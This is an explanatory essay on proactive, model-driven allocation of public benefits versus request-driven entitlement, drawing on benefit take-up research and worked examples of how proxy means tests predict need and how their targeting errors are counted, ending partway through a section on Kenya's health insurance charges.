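# Proactive AI allocation, request-driven entitlement and paternalism

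## What changes when help follows an inference instead of a request?

Governments and aid agencies give most benefits and services to people who ask for them. Under this system, called request-driven entitlement, the institution pays only after a person claims a benefit and shows that they meet the conditions. Under proactive allocation, the institution selects the recipients and starts the process without waiting for a claim. It may rely on a record, such as a birth registration, or on a model that estimates who is in need. The model may be a simple weighted formula or a machine-learning system that uses hundreds of variables.

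A parent who wants a child allowance finds the form, fills in the child's name and date of birth, and sends it off. An official checks the birth against the register, and the payments begin. If the parent never sends the form, nothing happens.

Jocelyn Escanuela was fighting an eviction when a stranger phoned to offer her $6,000 and a personal assistant to get her through her crisis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can L.A. stop homelessness before it starts?* (2025). She had not applied for this help, and the offer sounded like a scam. But the caller worked for Los Angeles County, where a statistical model had put her on a list of people at high risk of becoming homeless.

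### Who starts, and how need is established

These cases differ in two ways at once, and it is easy to run the two together. One difference is who starts the process: the parent did, whereas in Los Angeles the county did. The other is how the institution establishes need. The official who checked the register looked up the qualifying fact itself, which is verified eligibility. Los Angeles County could not look up whether Escanuela was going to lose her home, so it estimated the risk from other facts that correlate with it. That is inferred need. Either way of starting can go with either way of establishing need:

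| | Eligibility verified from a record | Need inferred by a model |
|---|---|---|
| **The person starts** | A parent sends in a form and an official checks the birth register | An Indonesian household travels to a registration site, where a formula scores its possessions |
| **The institution starts** | Norway pays child benefit after a hospital birth, with no application | Los Angeles County phones a person whom a model ranks as high-risk |

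In the Indonesian example, a formula decided who qualified for aid, but some households still had to apply. A proxy means test (PMT) estimates a household's living standard from traits that an interviewer can observe, such as its roof or its motorbike. Indonesia uses one to choose families for a cash programme called PKH. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 400 villages to one of two enrolment methods that used the same test. In one group, households that wanted the money had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the test there. In the other, government interviewers drew up a list, visited people at home and enrolled whoever passed.

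Mexico's Progresa programme enrolled people automatically based on a proxy means test. When the government extended it to cities under the name Oportunidades, it kept the test but required people to apply.

When a proxy means test rejects a poor family because its roof is too good, the inference is at fault, whether the family applied for the test or an interviewer came to the door. Alatas and colleagues estimate that even the very poorest households rarely had more than a 40 percent chance of passing, while some with more than twice the qualifying income still had a 5 to 10 percent chance. Those odds come from the formula, but who starts the process affects which households are scored. This mattered a good deal in Indonesia, where villages that required applications ended up with poorer recipients, though that finding is about the effect of requests rather than inference.

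*Improving Targeting Outcomes through Attention to Delivery Systems*, part of a World Bank book on targeting, finds a risk of exclusion in both "on-demand" intake, which stays open but depends on the applicant's initiative, and "administrator-driven" sweeps in the field. Indonesia, for example, ran its survey every three years, so a family that fell into poverty a month after the interviewers left could have a long wait.

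### The proposal for government without applications

Some writers want it to be normal for institutions to act before anyone asks. In *From one-stop shop to no-stop shop*, Scholta, Mertens and colleagues proposed that governments move beyond the "one-stop shop", a single office or website where a citizen handles everything, to a system where the citizen takes no action and fills in no form. Maia, who heads the company Colab, makes a more political case in *Zero-click government*. Maia argues that applications made sense when information was scarce and expensive to check, but that where the state already holds reliable data, waiting for a form leaves it to the people least equipped to start the process. Maia would therefore have institutions act when "credible signals" indicate need, in defined domains and with explicit legal authority. People could still apply, contest a decision and, "where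 appropriate", opt out.

Maia's argument is good for some of the cases it covers. Maia gives three examples: income support that starts when verified earnings fall below a legal threshold, child benefit that follows a birth registration, and preventive health outreach triggered by clinical risk indicators. In the first two, the state would be reading a fact it already holds, so a form adds little except work. The health outreach relies on a prediction. The case for sparing people paperwork about things the state already knows does not extend to things it only suspects, and Maia's phrase "vulnerability or eligibility" obscures this difference.

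Researchers on digital government have been more cautious. *Inclusion through proactive public services* (Bharosa, Oude Luttighuis and colleagues, 2021) classifies Dutch services by how eligibility and delivery work, and concludes that a fully proactive service is sometimes neither possible nor desirable. *The Long and Winding Road of Digital Public Services* (Scholta and Lindgren, 2019) says that proactive delivery suits only compulsory services with clear-cut eligibility criteria. Taken literally, that rules out the existing Los Angeles calls and Indonesian home visits, but both of those involve contact with the recipient, by phone or on the doorstep. It therefore seems that an institution can skip all contact only where it can look up the qualifying fact.

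### From a notice to a substitution

"Acting first" also covers very different amounts of acting. From mild to strong, an institution can take these steps:

1. It can tell people that they may qualify. The lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill of this kind on 29 September 2026. As Enneking (2026), in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening*, reported, municipalities could use personal data, including data from the tax authority, to point residents to support they may be missing. The bill also needs the Senate's approval. The Dutch government's factsheet adds that people can opt out of being contacted, that agencies may never use the data for fraud investigations, and that residents must still apply for the benefit themselves.

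2. It can fill in the form. In Estonia, once parents register a birth, an offer of family benefits appears in their online account within a week, according to Adams, in *Modernising Access to Social Protection*, a study of practice in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. (Adams elsewhere counts Estonia among the countries that grant child benefit automatically, which shows how loosely people use the word.)

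3. It can pay unless the person opts out. Nobody has to say yes, but a no still counts.

4. It can act without consent. A town that puts fluoride in the water supply does this to everyone who drinks it.

5. It can replace what the person asked for with what a model recommends. Suppose that a tenant asks for help with rent arrears and the office offers a place on a budgeting course instead, because its model predicts that the course will do more good. The tenant has made a request, and the request has lost to a forecast.

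Payments made without an application can fall under either the third step or the fourth, depending on whether the recipient can decline. According to Adams, Slovakia pays its childbirth allowance without the family having to do anything. Since 2012, Canada has enrolled people in its basic old-age pension when it has enough data on them, and close to half of new pensioners now fill in no form. Few people object to receiving a pension, so the lack of an application seems to matter little, but it would matter more if the state sent a social worker to someone who hadn't asked for one.

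Nikiforova, Bharosa and colleagues (2023), in *PPPS'2023*, summarise several scales of this sort from the literature. One has seven steps and runs from "pull", where citizens search for information in different places, to "push", where a service is provided automatically when a life event occurs. Another classifies services by whether the recipient opts in, opts out or has no choice. Substitution goes beyond the "push" end of the first scale, because the person asked for one thing and received another.

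How accurate an inference must be depends on what the institution does with it. Sending a letter to someone wrongly thought to qualify wastes postage and perhaps raises false hopes. The same mistake does far more harm if it leads the institution to override a request.

### Which need a request reveals

So far "need" has meant whatever the institution is trying to find. Bradshaw's *A taxonomy of social need* (1972) distinguished four meanings that administrators and researchers already gave the word.

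Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that an expert or official sets, such as a nutritional minimum. Experts disagree about these standards and revise them, and Bradshaw noted that standards which apply middle-class norms to working-class lives invite a charge of paternalism (roughly, putting one's own judgement in place of another person's for that person's good). Felt need is what people say they want when asked, so it depends on whether they know a service exists and are willing to admit they want it. Expressed need is felt need that people act on, for instance by making a claim or joining a waiting list. People have comparative need if they do not receive a service that others with the same characteristics receive.

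A request shows expressed need and also felt need, since people do not usually demand what they do not feel they need. The absence of a request shows very little, because people may feel a need without voicing it. Bradshaw's reasons for this include stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures and not knowing about the service.

A model estimates normative or comparative need. In Indonesia, officials set a consumption line at 80 percent of the poverty line, which is a normative standard, and a formula estimates who falls below it. Risk scores are closer to comparative need. Bradshaw's own illustration of comparative need is much like a risk score. Some local health authorities kept a register of babies for special attention, based on conditions previously associated with disability, such as a forceps delivery or an older mother. This does not quite fit the definition of comparative need,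 under which the register should list babies who resemble those already receiving the service. It actually lists babies who resemble those who later turned out to have a disability. Someone building a model today must also choose between learning from past recipients and learning from past outcomes, and the two can identify different people.

Bradshaw then treated each kind of need as present or absent and worked through the combinations. Some people need help by the experts' standard, by comparison with others and in their own eyes, but have not asked for it. Bradshaw called them "the iceberg below the waterline" and suggested that a housing authority short of homes might put them ahead of applicants who already had adequate housing. Other people need help by the experts' standard and by comparison with others, but neither feel the need nor ask for help. Bradshaw's example is a new mother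 who receives an unwanted visit from a health visitor.

A model can give the same score to someone who has been waiting for help and someone who would like to be left alone. This is the basic difficulty with acting only on an inference. Asking is the obvious way to tell them apart, which is a reason to prefer milder steps whenever the need is inferred.

Los Angeles offers a little evidence on the relative size of the two groups. The people whom the model ranked at highest risk were mostly not in ordinary prevention programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *A computer model predicts who will become homeless in L.A* (2022) reported that fewer than two dozen of them had received such services in two years. Yet a case worker told the Santa Monica Daily Press that nine in ten people agree to sign up once they believe the offer is real. That suggests many people felt a need for help but had not asked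 for it. But the nine-in-ten figure counts only people whom the county reached and convinced, and accepting several thousand dollars is weak evidence that someone felt a need before the county called.

### Rights, places and refusals

The Dutch bill and the Los Angeles programme also differ in what a person can insist on. With an entitlement, the law sets conditions and the institution must pay everyone who meets them, however many there are. A rejected applicant can argue that the office got the facts or the rule wrong. With discretionary help, the institution has a limited budget or number of places and chooses whom to serve. Someone left out usually has no comparable argument, because fitting the description did not guarantee them a place.

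When a Dutch municipality tells a resident about an unclaimed benefit, take-up (the share of eligible people who receive it) rises and the state spends more, but no other claimant loses anything. The Los Angeles programme, by contrast, can handle about 750 people a year, so using a rule that selects Escanuela means somebody else is not called.

When a programme's coverage, the share of the population it has room to serve, is smaller than the share in need, some people go without help however recipients are selected. A better model would therefore not eliminate refusals. The data behind the Los Angeles model included some 47,000 people, of whom 7 percent, or about 3,300, became homeless. Even if the county had identified all of them in advance, it would have had room for fewer than a quarter of them in a year. This comparison is rough because the sample is not a yearly caseload.

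Waiting for requests also selects who gets help. Bradshaw pointed out that housing authorities were giving homes to whoever came first, or to old people "articulate, energetic, and knowledgeable enough" to get onto the list. Officials never had to defend this as a selection rule.

### Accuracy, autonomy and accountability

Three standards apply to any of these arrangements. The first is accuracy, or whether help reaches the people it is for. It is usually measured by exclusion error, the share of intended recipients whom the institution does not select, and inclusion error, the share of those selected who are not intended recipients. Using either measure assumes that the institution has defined the right need.

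Autonomy concerns whether people decide for themselves if they want help, and what kind. An application form protects this well, at least for those who manage to fill it in. A letter offering help protects it nearly as well, but substituting an inference for the person's request hardly protects it at all.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to give reasons, hear objections and correct mistakes. Nikiforova and colleagues observe that people can be held responsible only if they had control and knowledge, and that algorithmic decision-making can undermine both. In Los Angeles, neither Escanuela nor the programme's associate director knew which facts had put her on the list. She had little reason to mind, but half of the people the county draws from the list get no call and no money, because the programme is being run as a randomised trial. They never learn of the list,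 so they cannot ask why they were on it or object to what followed.

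## Who goes without when help must be requested?

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports that 83 percent of eligible Americans received SNAP, formerly food stamps, in 2012, but only 42 percent of eligible elderly people did. Few of the older people who went without had applied and been refused. In a sample of about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who probably qualified but were not enrolled, fewer than 3 percent had applied in the previous ten years.

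Take-up varies a great deal between programmes and over time. MIT lecture slides compile these US estimates:

| Benefit | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash aid to poor families (AFDC, then TANF from 1996) | 82% (1995) | 28% (2012) |
| Food assistance (SNAP), households | 65% (1996) | 84% (2019) |
| Public health insurance (Medicaid), adults | 67% (2009) | 46% (2014–17) |
| Public health insurance (Medicaid), children | 84% (2009) | 65% (2014–17) |
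| Tax credit for low earners (EITC) | 77–81% (2005–09) | – |

The fall in the Medicaid rows may not be real. The 2009 estimates leave out eligible people who had other insurance, while the later ones count them as missing out, even though someone with a good employer plan may be missing very little. Still, the National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) points out that take-up is often so low that small errors in estimating who qualifies cannot explain the gap.

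Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?*, find that the last thirty years were more complicated than the usual theory that targeted programmes are hard to use and universal ones easy. Cash aid and food assistance are both for people on low incomes, but one became easier to use while the other became harder. A Health Affairs brief (2020) reports take-up of roughly 30 to 80 percent for targeted benefits and almost 100 percent for Social Security. But American retirees also have to claim Social Security, so having to ask cannot fully explain the difference.

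### Why people do not claim

Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide administrative burden, the difficulty a person faces in claiming a benefit, into three costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a benefit exists and what it requires. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include stigma, shame, stress and the loss of autonomy when an official looks into one's life.

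*Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes, Michener and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a fifth of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) do not get it. Nearly two-thirds of those people do not file a tax return, often because they earn too little to have to. Among childless people who had filed but not claimed the credit, a letter explaining it raised take-up by 31 percentage points. This large effect suggests that many of them had not known about the credit.

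Arkansas provides an example of compliance costs. When the state made some Medicaid recipients report their work online, more than 18,000 people lost coverage. One study estimated that 95 percent of them still qualified, because they were working or should have been exempt.

Some people ask for help and still go without. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* (2026), a brief from the think tank CBPP, summarises a study by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East of about a decade of one state's SNAP records. The state refused nearly two in three new applications. It refused 35 percent of all new applications for procedural reasons, meaning that the family had not completed the process, and approved slightly more. When existing recipients had to prove their eligibility again, 32 percent failed for procedural reasons.

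CBPP says that these people lost out "not because they are ineligible", but a procedural refusal doesn't show that an applicant was eligible. Some applicants may have dropped out because they found a job. The recertification figures are stronger evidence for CBPP's claim, because households with no earnings, who very probably still qualified, failed for procedural reasons as often as everyone else. Work requirements also raised the overall refusal rate from 60 to 65 percent, and the whole increase came from procedural refusals.

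The role of stigma is less clear. Lasky-Fink et al. (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, ask why people don't claim benefits that are clearly worth the effort, and why even successful efforts to cut burdens have not closed the gaps. Shame could be one reason, but another set of MIT slides describes both the theory and the evidence on stigma as limited.

Some people don't apply because they expect to be refused, a fourth reason that does not fit neatly under any of the three costs. South Korea's president called the application requirement "very cruel" in 2025, and the debate that followed prompted Lee's *Application-Requirementism* (2026), which looks at why people go without. Lee cites a survey of people below the poverty line who were not receiving the country's basic livelihood or medical allowances. The most common reason for not applying, given by 19.3 percent, was that they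 thought the criteria were too strict for them to qualify. Only 1.9 percent had not known about the programme, and 1.3 percent found the process too complex and burdensome.

So expected refusal was about ten times as common as ignorance, although the three answers together cover less than a quarter of the respondents and Lee does not list the rest. Expecting refusal also does not show that the rules would have excluded the person. Korea had 372 central and 4,344 local welfare programmes in 2024, many of which calculate a claimant's "countable income" in ways that are hard to follow. A person who expects refusal may have understood a strict rule correctly or misunderstood an obscure one, and an eligibility check by a caseworker or online screener would help only if they had misunderstood.

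### The argument for making people ask

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that the trouble of applying, treated so far as waste, can usefully keep away people who need the help less, an effect called self-targeting.

Suppose a benefit is worth $50 and claiming it takes four hours in a queue. Claiming is worthwhile for someone who earns $5 an hour and gives up $20 in wages, but not for someone who earns $20 an hour and would give up $80. The queue therefore deters the higher earner without the office checking anyone's wages. But the low earner still loses four hours, and nobody gains from that lost time, so the queue is worth having only if the money it saves or redirects matters more than the time it wastes.

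The argument depends on the burden of applying being heavier for people who need the benefit less. If a long form replaces the queue, the reverse may be true, because people with little schooling take longest to fill it in. Deshpande and Li (2019) show in an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* that the same model then gives the opposite result, and the burden screens out the people the programme is for. Behavioural economists reach a similar conclusion by arguing that poverty uses up so much attention that poor people are more likely to leave even very worthwhile paperwork undone.

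Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a burden screens out the right people.

### A trip to the registration site in Indonesia

The best evidence for self-targeting is the Indonesian village experiment by Alatas and colleagues, which compared applications for the PKH cash programme with home visits by interviewers. Applying cost an average household about $1.70 in time and fares, while the programme paid an average of $130 a year for up to six years.

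Even this small burden affected who applied. At the 5th percentile of consumption, 61 percent of households applied, compared with 39 percent at the median and 10 percent at the 95th percentile. Alatas and colleagues conclude that better-off households mostly stayed away because they correctly expected to fail the asset test, and that the value of people's time had little to do with it. A household with median consumption had a 3.6 percent chance of passing, compared with up to about 40 percent for the poorest. By rough arithmetic, the trip was worth an expected $50 a year to the poorest households and less than $5 to the median household.

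Applications directed benefits more accurately among both the poorest and the better-off. Of the poorest 5 percent, 16 percent received benefits where they had to apply, compared with 7 percent where interviewers chose whom to visit. In the better-off half of the population, none of whom should have received anything, the shares were 1 percent and 2.5 percent. Recipients in the application villages consumed 21 percent less on average than recipients in the other villages. Alatas and colleagues estimate that, for the same budget, applications would reduce the poverty gap (the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line) by 29 to 41 percent more, even after counting the time that unsuccessful applicants lost.

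The comparison between 16 and 7 percent warrants caution because it rests on about 250 very poor households, only about 30 of whom received anything, and in one of the paper's statistical tests the reduction in exclusion error is not significant. Facilitators also held meetings in each hamlet to explain that the programme was for the very poor and to give examples of the application questions. Without these meetings, people might have judged their chances less accurately.

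More importantly, the interviewers' villages were a weak version of proactive allocation, because interviewers gave the full asset test to only about 35 percent of households and anyone missing from their list had no chance of qualifying. Alatas and colleagues simulated a system that tested everybody. Compared with that system, requiring applications produced more exclusion errors, though the difference was only marginally significant, and far fewer inclusion errors. An institution that reached everyone would probably leave out no more of the poor than an application system does, but it would pay more people who aren't poor.

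None of this supports making applications harder. The researchers also varied the distance to the registration site. Moving it about 1.6 kilometres closer raised the number of applicants by 15 percent, and they found no sign that it changed the mix of rich and poor applicants.

### Two American tests

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo instead made claiming easier. They studied older Pennsylvanians who were on Medicaid and so probably qualified for SNAP. One group received a letter telling them so and a reminder postcard. Another received almost the same letter, but with the phone number of a charity whose staff would fill in the application over the phone and help collect the documents. A control group received nothing.

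Within nine months, 6 percent of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got only the letter and 18 percent of those who were also offered help. The letter alone cost about $20 per extra person enrolled, and the letter with the offer of help cost about $60.

The new recipients were less needy than the people who enrolled unprompted. SNAP pays less to people with higher net incomes, and the average monthly benefit was $146 in the control group, $115 with the letter and $101 with the letter and help. Those who enrolled after a letter had also been less ill. Removing a burden thus let in people who needed the money less, which seems to support Nichols and Zeckhauser. However, the 70 percent of letter recipients who never phoned looked needier on the same measures than those who did, and a letter removes a burden only for people who open it, read it and act on it.

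Deshpande and Li studied what happens when claiming disability benefits gets harder, using 118 closures of local Social Security offices. These offices help people apply but do not judge their medical condition. They compared areas that had lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs at least two years later. Applications fell by 10 percent after a closure, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent.

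The closures reduced awards by a larger share than applications, so they did not mostly put off people with weak claims. An area that used to produce 100 applications and 55 awards would now produce 90 applications and about 46 awards, which lowers the success rate from 55 to 51 percent. Applications fell by 14 percent among people who had not finished high school and by 5 percent among college graduates.

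The losses were concentrated in the middle of the severity scale. Applications fell most, by 34 percent, among people who would have lost at first but won on appeal, compared with 3 percent among people with very severe and lasting conditions and 5 percent among people whom officials would have rejected. Judgments of how harmful the closures were therefore depend on whether the people who would have won on appeal should win. Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs were 5.4 times the benefits if current standards are right, but find a net gain in the extreme case where only the most severely disabled deserve support.

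### Why the studies disagree

Kleinman (2026) describes the conflict in this literature as unresolved. Some of the conflict seems to come from differences in what applicants had to do. Indonesian applicants had to turn up and answer an interviewer's questions. American disability claimants must assemble medical records and complete long forms, and people got help with this at the offices that closed. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 percent of the fall in applications to longer drives, and 54 percent to crowding at the offices that remained.

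The studies also drew on different groups of people. The Indonesian villages included many households that were not poor, and the effort of applying could keep many of them from doing so. Nearly everyone in the Pennsylvania sample probably qualified already, so the burden could affect little except which eligible people received the benefit.

The two studies also used different measures. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compared the people who enrolled because of their letters with those who would have enrolled anyway. Deshpande and Li measured whether the share of successful applications rose or fell. By that second measure, the Pennsylvania letters made almost no difference, because the state rejected about a quarter of applications in all three groups. The two American results therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both, burdens rarely deter the neediest of the people who claim at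 all, and mostly affect those with real but less extreme needs.

Whether deterring such people is good depends on the kind of benefit. With a fixed budget, deterring the less needy leaves more for others. But SNAP is an entitlement. Although an older Pennsylvanian due $16 a month is less needy than one due $194, the law grants both the money. Self-targeting in SNAP therefore saves public funds by not paying people what they are owed.

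### How much could acting first recover?

Proactive allocation can reach people who qualify for help but don't know about it, are put off by the forms or are embarrassed to ask, though it can't help people whom the rules exclude. The proportions of these two groups differ so much between programmes that a single figure would be of little use, but a few cases give a sense of the range.

Virginia is one of the more hopeful cases. In *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net*, Cholli and Wu (2026) find that nearly half of the eligible children there who are not enrolled in Medicaid already receive some other benefit. The state has a file on those children and could in principle use it as a starting point for reaching them. This share is an upper limit, though, because Cholli and Wu infer eligibility from enrolment in another programme, and they allow that some families may not value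 the extra benefit much.

California also holds records on many of the people it misses. Iselin, Mackay and Unrath found that only 54 percent of eligible households on SNAP received the state's own tax credit for low earners. Roughly 270,000 of the households that missed out had not filed a state tax return, but nearly 98,000 had filed one without claiming either the state or the federal credit, and another 40,000 had claimed only the federal one. The tax authority already had returns from the last two groups. The amounts were small, averaging about $170 per household, which may be why people didn't claim them and is also a reason to pay them automatically.

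In Korea, by contrast, the government uses a data system to look for people who need support but are not receiving it. Lee reports that only 4.3 percent of the people it identified between 2016 and 2021 were approved for the basic livelihood benefits. Some of the rest may not have been in serious need, and some may have received other help. Even so, finding people did not get the great majority of them onto the state's main anti-poverty programme. Lee concludes that strict criteria and poor awareness of programmes matter more than the application itself. The evidence is good on strictness but weaker on awareness, since few people in the survey said they had never heard of the benefit.

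In Indonesia, about 60 percent of the very poor applied and 16 percent received benefits, so about a quarter of the applicants were accepted. If everyone else had applied and been accepted at the same rate, the share with benefits would have risen from 16 percent to roughly 27 percent. The other 73 percent would have failed the asset test.

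## How does a proxy means test infer need, and how are its mistakes counted?

The proxy means test that rejected most of Indonesia's very poor applicants probably worked much as its designers expected. The method relies on a short calculation that typically errs by making very poor households look better off than they are.

### Where the method came from

An ordinary means test compares a person's income with a limit, so it requires knowing that income. Grosh and Baker's 1995 World Bank working paper, *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, explained why this rarely works in poor countries. Applicants have a reason to understate their income, and tax and payroll records mostly cover the better-off. Even an honest answer can mislead, because it usually leaves out crops a family grows and eats, and a farm worker's earnings change with the seasons.

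Officials improvised ways to judge need. Teachers in Honduras visited pupils' homes to identify the poor ones, with no guidelines on what to look for. In Belize, clerks set hospital fees using income bands that nobody had raised since 1967, and put nearly every patient in the same low band.

Chile used a more systematic method from 1980. Social workers recorded each household's location, housing, schooling and work on a form, and a points score determined who received cash transfers and subsidies for water and housing. Grosh and Baker tested the same idea on surveys from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru, where they could check each prediction against the household's actual consumption.

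### From a survey to a score

A proxy means test starts with long survey interviews of several thousand households. Interviewers record what each household consumes, including home-grown food, and traits that are easier to observe, such as the number of rooms or the type of toilet. Analysts prefer consumption to income because people report it more honestly and it varies less from month to month.

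Next comes a regression, a calculation that finds the weights with which the traits best predict consumption in the survey. Analysts usually predict the logarithm of consumption per person, so that a few very rich households do not dominate the result. The formula looks like this:

ln(predicted consumption) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a trait, each b is its weight, and b₀ is the starting value. Once officials have the weights, they need only the traits to score any other household in the country. They then set a cut-off, and households that score below it qualify.

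The household and weights in this example are invented. The household has five members, an earth floor, electricity and a radio, and its head attended school for seven years.

| Trait | Weight | This household | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | 9.00 |
| Household members | −0.12 each | 5 | −0.60 |
| Years of schooling of the head | +0.04 each | 7 | +0.28 |
| Cement floor | +0.30 | No | 0 |
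| Electricity | +0.25 | Yes | +0.25 |
| Radio | +0.15 | Yes | +0.15 |
| **Total** | | | **9.08** |

Undoing the logarithm turns the score of 9.08 into predicted consumption of about 8,800 a month per person. If the cut-off is 8,000, the household does not qualify. Without the radio, its score would be 8.93, or about 7,600 a month, and it would qualify. The radio has a positive weight because households with radios tend to consume more. It therefore adds about 1,200 to this household's prediction, whatever the radio is worth and whether or not the household consumes more.

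Designers have to choose between traits that predict need well and those that an official can check. Grosh and Baker point out that a social worker can easily verify where a house is and what its walls are made of, while a family can hide a radio or a bicycle before the visit. A trait can also be easy to check but nearly useless for identifying the poor. In Lima in 1990, about 90 percent of people had electricity, so asking whether a household had it separated few poor households from the rest. Because the supply had become very unreliable, Grosh and Baker suggested asking how many hours a day it worked.

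### Why the poorest look better off than they are

Traits never account for all the differences in consumption between households. R², the usual measure of how much they account for, runs from 0 (none of the differences) to 1 (all of them). Grosh and Baker's fullest formula for Jamaica had an R² of 0.41.

The poorest households usually have few possessions and little schooling, which the formula includes, but they have often also suffered a misfortune that it leaves out, such as an illness or a failed harvest. The formula's estimate of their living standard is therefore below average but still too high. Its estimate for the richest households is too low, because they have usually had some good luck that their roofs and toilets do not reveal.

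It is possible to work out the size of this effect under simple assumptions, namely that true and predicted log consumption together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and that the formula fits new households as well as it fitted the survey. In a least-squares regression, the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions. It follows that the covariance between predicted and true values equals the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of the true values. Dividing by the variance of the true values gives the average prediction for households at any true level:

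average predicted distance from the mean = R² × true distance from the mean

So a household one standard deviation below the mean is predicted, on average, to be only R² standard deviations below it. With an R² of 0.46, that is 0.46 standard deviations.

Suppose a household at the mean of the log scale consumes 10,000 a month and the standard deviation on that scale is 0.6. A household one standard deviation below the mean consumes about 5,500, but the typical prediction for it is about 7,600. At two standard deviations below, consumption is about 3,000 and the typical prediction is about 5,800, nearly double the actual amount.

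In *A poor means test?* (2018), Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle compared versions of the proxy means test on data from nine African countries. Writing for the IMF in 2017, they explained that the test's statistical properties often lead it to overestimate living standards for the poorest. They found that methods designed around the poor generally do better. One is quantile regression, which fits the formula to a chosen point low in the distribution instead of to the average.

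The formula is still right on average for households with the same predicted consumption. Among those predicted to consume 6,000, some are poorer than that and some richer, and on the log scale the errors cancel out. The bias appears only when one starts with the households that really are poor, as an anti-poverty programme does, and checks what the formula predicts for them.

The harm from shrinkage depends on how the institution uses the score. If a programme gives its 200 places to the households with the 200 lowest scores, only their order matters, and shrinking every estimate towards the middle doesn't change it. The programme will still pick some wrong households, because the formula omits illnesses and bad harvests that would have changed the order.

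If a programme instead accepts everyone below a fixed sum, the squeezing of predictions toward the average can leave too few households under the line. Grosh and Baker's simplest formula for Jamaica used only location and predicted average consumption above the poverty line in every area, so nobody qualified.

A third option is to charge people a percentage of their predicted income, as Kenya does. Nearly all of the error in the prediction then carries over into the amount they are charged.

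### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a district has 1,000 households and a programme has 200 places, meant for the poorest 200. The formula gives 110 places to households in that group and the other 90 to households outside it, so 90 of the poorest 200 households get no help.

Exclusion error = intended households missed ÷ all intended households = 90 ÷ 200 = 45%

Inclusion error = unintended households selected ÷ all households selected = 90 ÷ 200 = 45%

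The two rates match because the programme has as many places as intended recipients, so each household wrongly let in takes the place of one wrongly left out. The formula misses nearly half of the 200 intended recipients, but it does much better than a lottery for the same places, which would reach only about 40 of them, an error of 80 percent.

If the programme expands to 300 places with the same formula, and 35 of the next 100 households in line belong to the intended group, it reaches 145 of the 200 intended households. Exclusion error falls to 27.5 percent, but inclusion error rises to about 52 percent (155 of 300). Even a perfect formula would have an inclusion error of 33 percent, because there are 100 more places than intended recipients. It is therefore hard to judge the formula from an error rate without knowing the programme's coverage.

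Sources also differ in what they divide by. Some divide the number of wrongly included households by the number that should have been excluded. In the first example, this gives a smaller figure, 90 out of 800, or 11 percent. This rate is the chance that a household outside the intended group gets in. It is legitimate to measure, but it looks reassuring largely because most households are outside the group, and it does not show how much of the budget goes to the wrong households.

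Grosh and Baker used the first pair of definitions, under the names "undercoverage" and "leakage". These are their results for Jamaica when the programme was meant for the poorest 30 percent of people:

| Traits in the formula | R² | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 0.11 | 100% | Nobody selected |
| Location and housing | 0.21 | 92% | 31% |
| The same plus family characteristics | 0.36 | 41% | 34% |
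| The same plus durable goods | 0.41 | 41% | 34% |
| Five strongest traits only | 0.34 | 48% | 36% |
| No formula, equal payment to everyone | – | 0% | 70% |

Adding durable goods to the formula raised R² but barely changed who was selected, which is a reason not to judge a formula by R² alone. It also makes it less of a worry, at least in Jamaica, that households might hide a radio to appear poorer.

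Grosh and Baker called the exclusion errors "disappointingly high" but still thought the method worthwhile because it reduced poverty more than equal payments did on the same budget. Before any payments, the poverty gap, averaged over the whole population as a share of the poverty line, was 10.3 percent. Equal payments to everyone lowered it to 9.6 percent, while paying the same total only to those the fullest formula selected lowered it to 8.3 percent.

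They also tried a more generous cut-off, much like the step from 200 to 300 places. Exclusion error fell from 41 to about 31 percent, and inclusion error rose from 34 to about 39 percent. Because the budget stayed the same, each recipient got less, and poverty fell slightly less than under the stricter cut-off. A looser cut-off helps people the formula would have missed, but unless the budget grows, part of their money comes from poor people who were already selected.

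Neither error rate measures how poor the missed households are. In Jamaica, half of the people wrongly excluded were in the tenth of the population just under the poverty line, and 17 percent were in the poorest tenth. By rough arithmetic, the formula missed about three-fifths of the people just under the line and about a fifth of the very poorest. It overestimated how well off many of the very poorest were, but most of them were so far below the line that they still qualified.

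The paper's best result came from fitting the formula to the poorest half of the population and applying it only to them, which reduced exclusion error to 13 percent. Grosh and Baker reasoned that better-off people might not bother to apply. The 13 percent figure is still optimistic, because it depends on the whole top half staying away and every poor household applying, and neither happened in the Indonesian villages.

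### Kenya's health insurance bills

Kenya uses a proxy means test to set the price of public health insurance. In October 2024 a new body, the Social Health Authority (SHA), took over this insurance from an older fund that had charged informal workers a flat 500 shillings a month if they chose to join. Registration is now compulsory. *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* (Bosire, 2026) gives the new charge as 2.75 percent of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month.

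About 83 percent of the workforce is informal and has no reliable record of income, according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026). The authority therefore predicts the income of these workers' households from 43 variables, including the roof, the toilet and the sex of the household head. The system is a linear regression, the technique Grosh and Baker used, though press reports call it AI. It has one set of weights for towns and another for the countryside.

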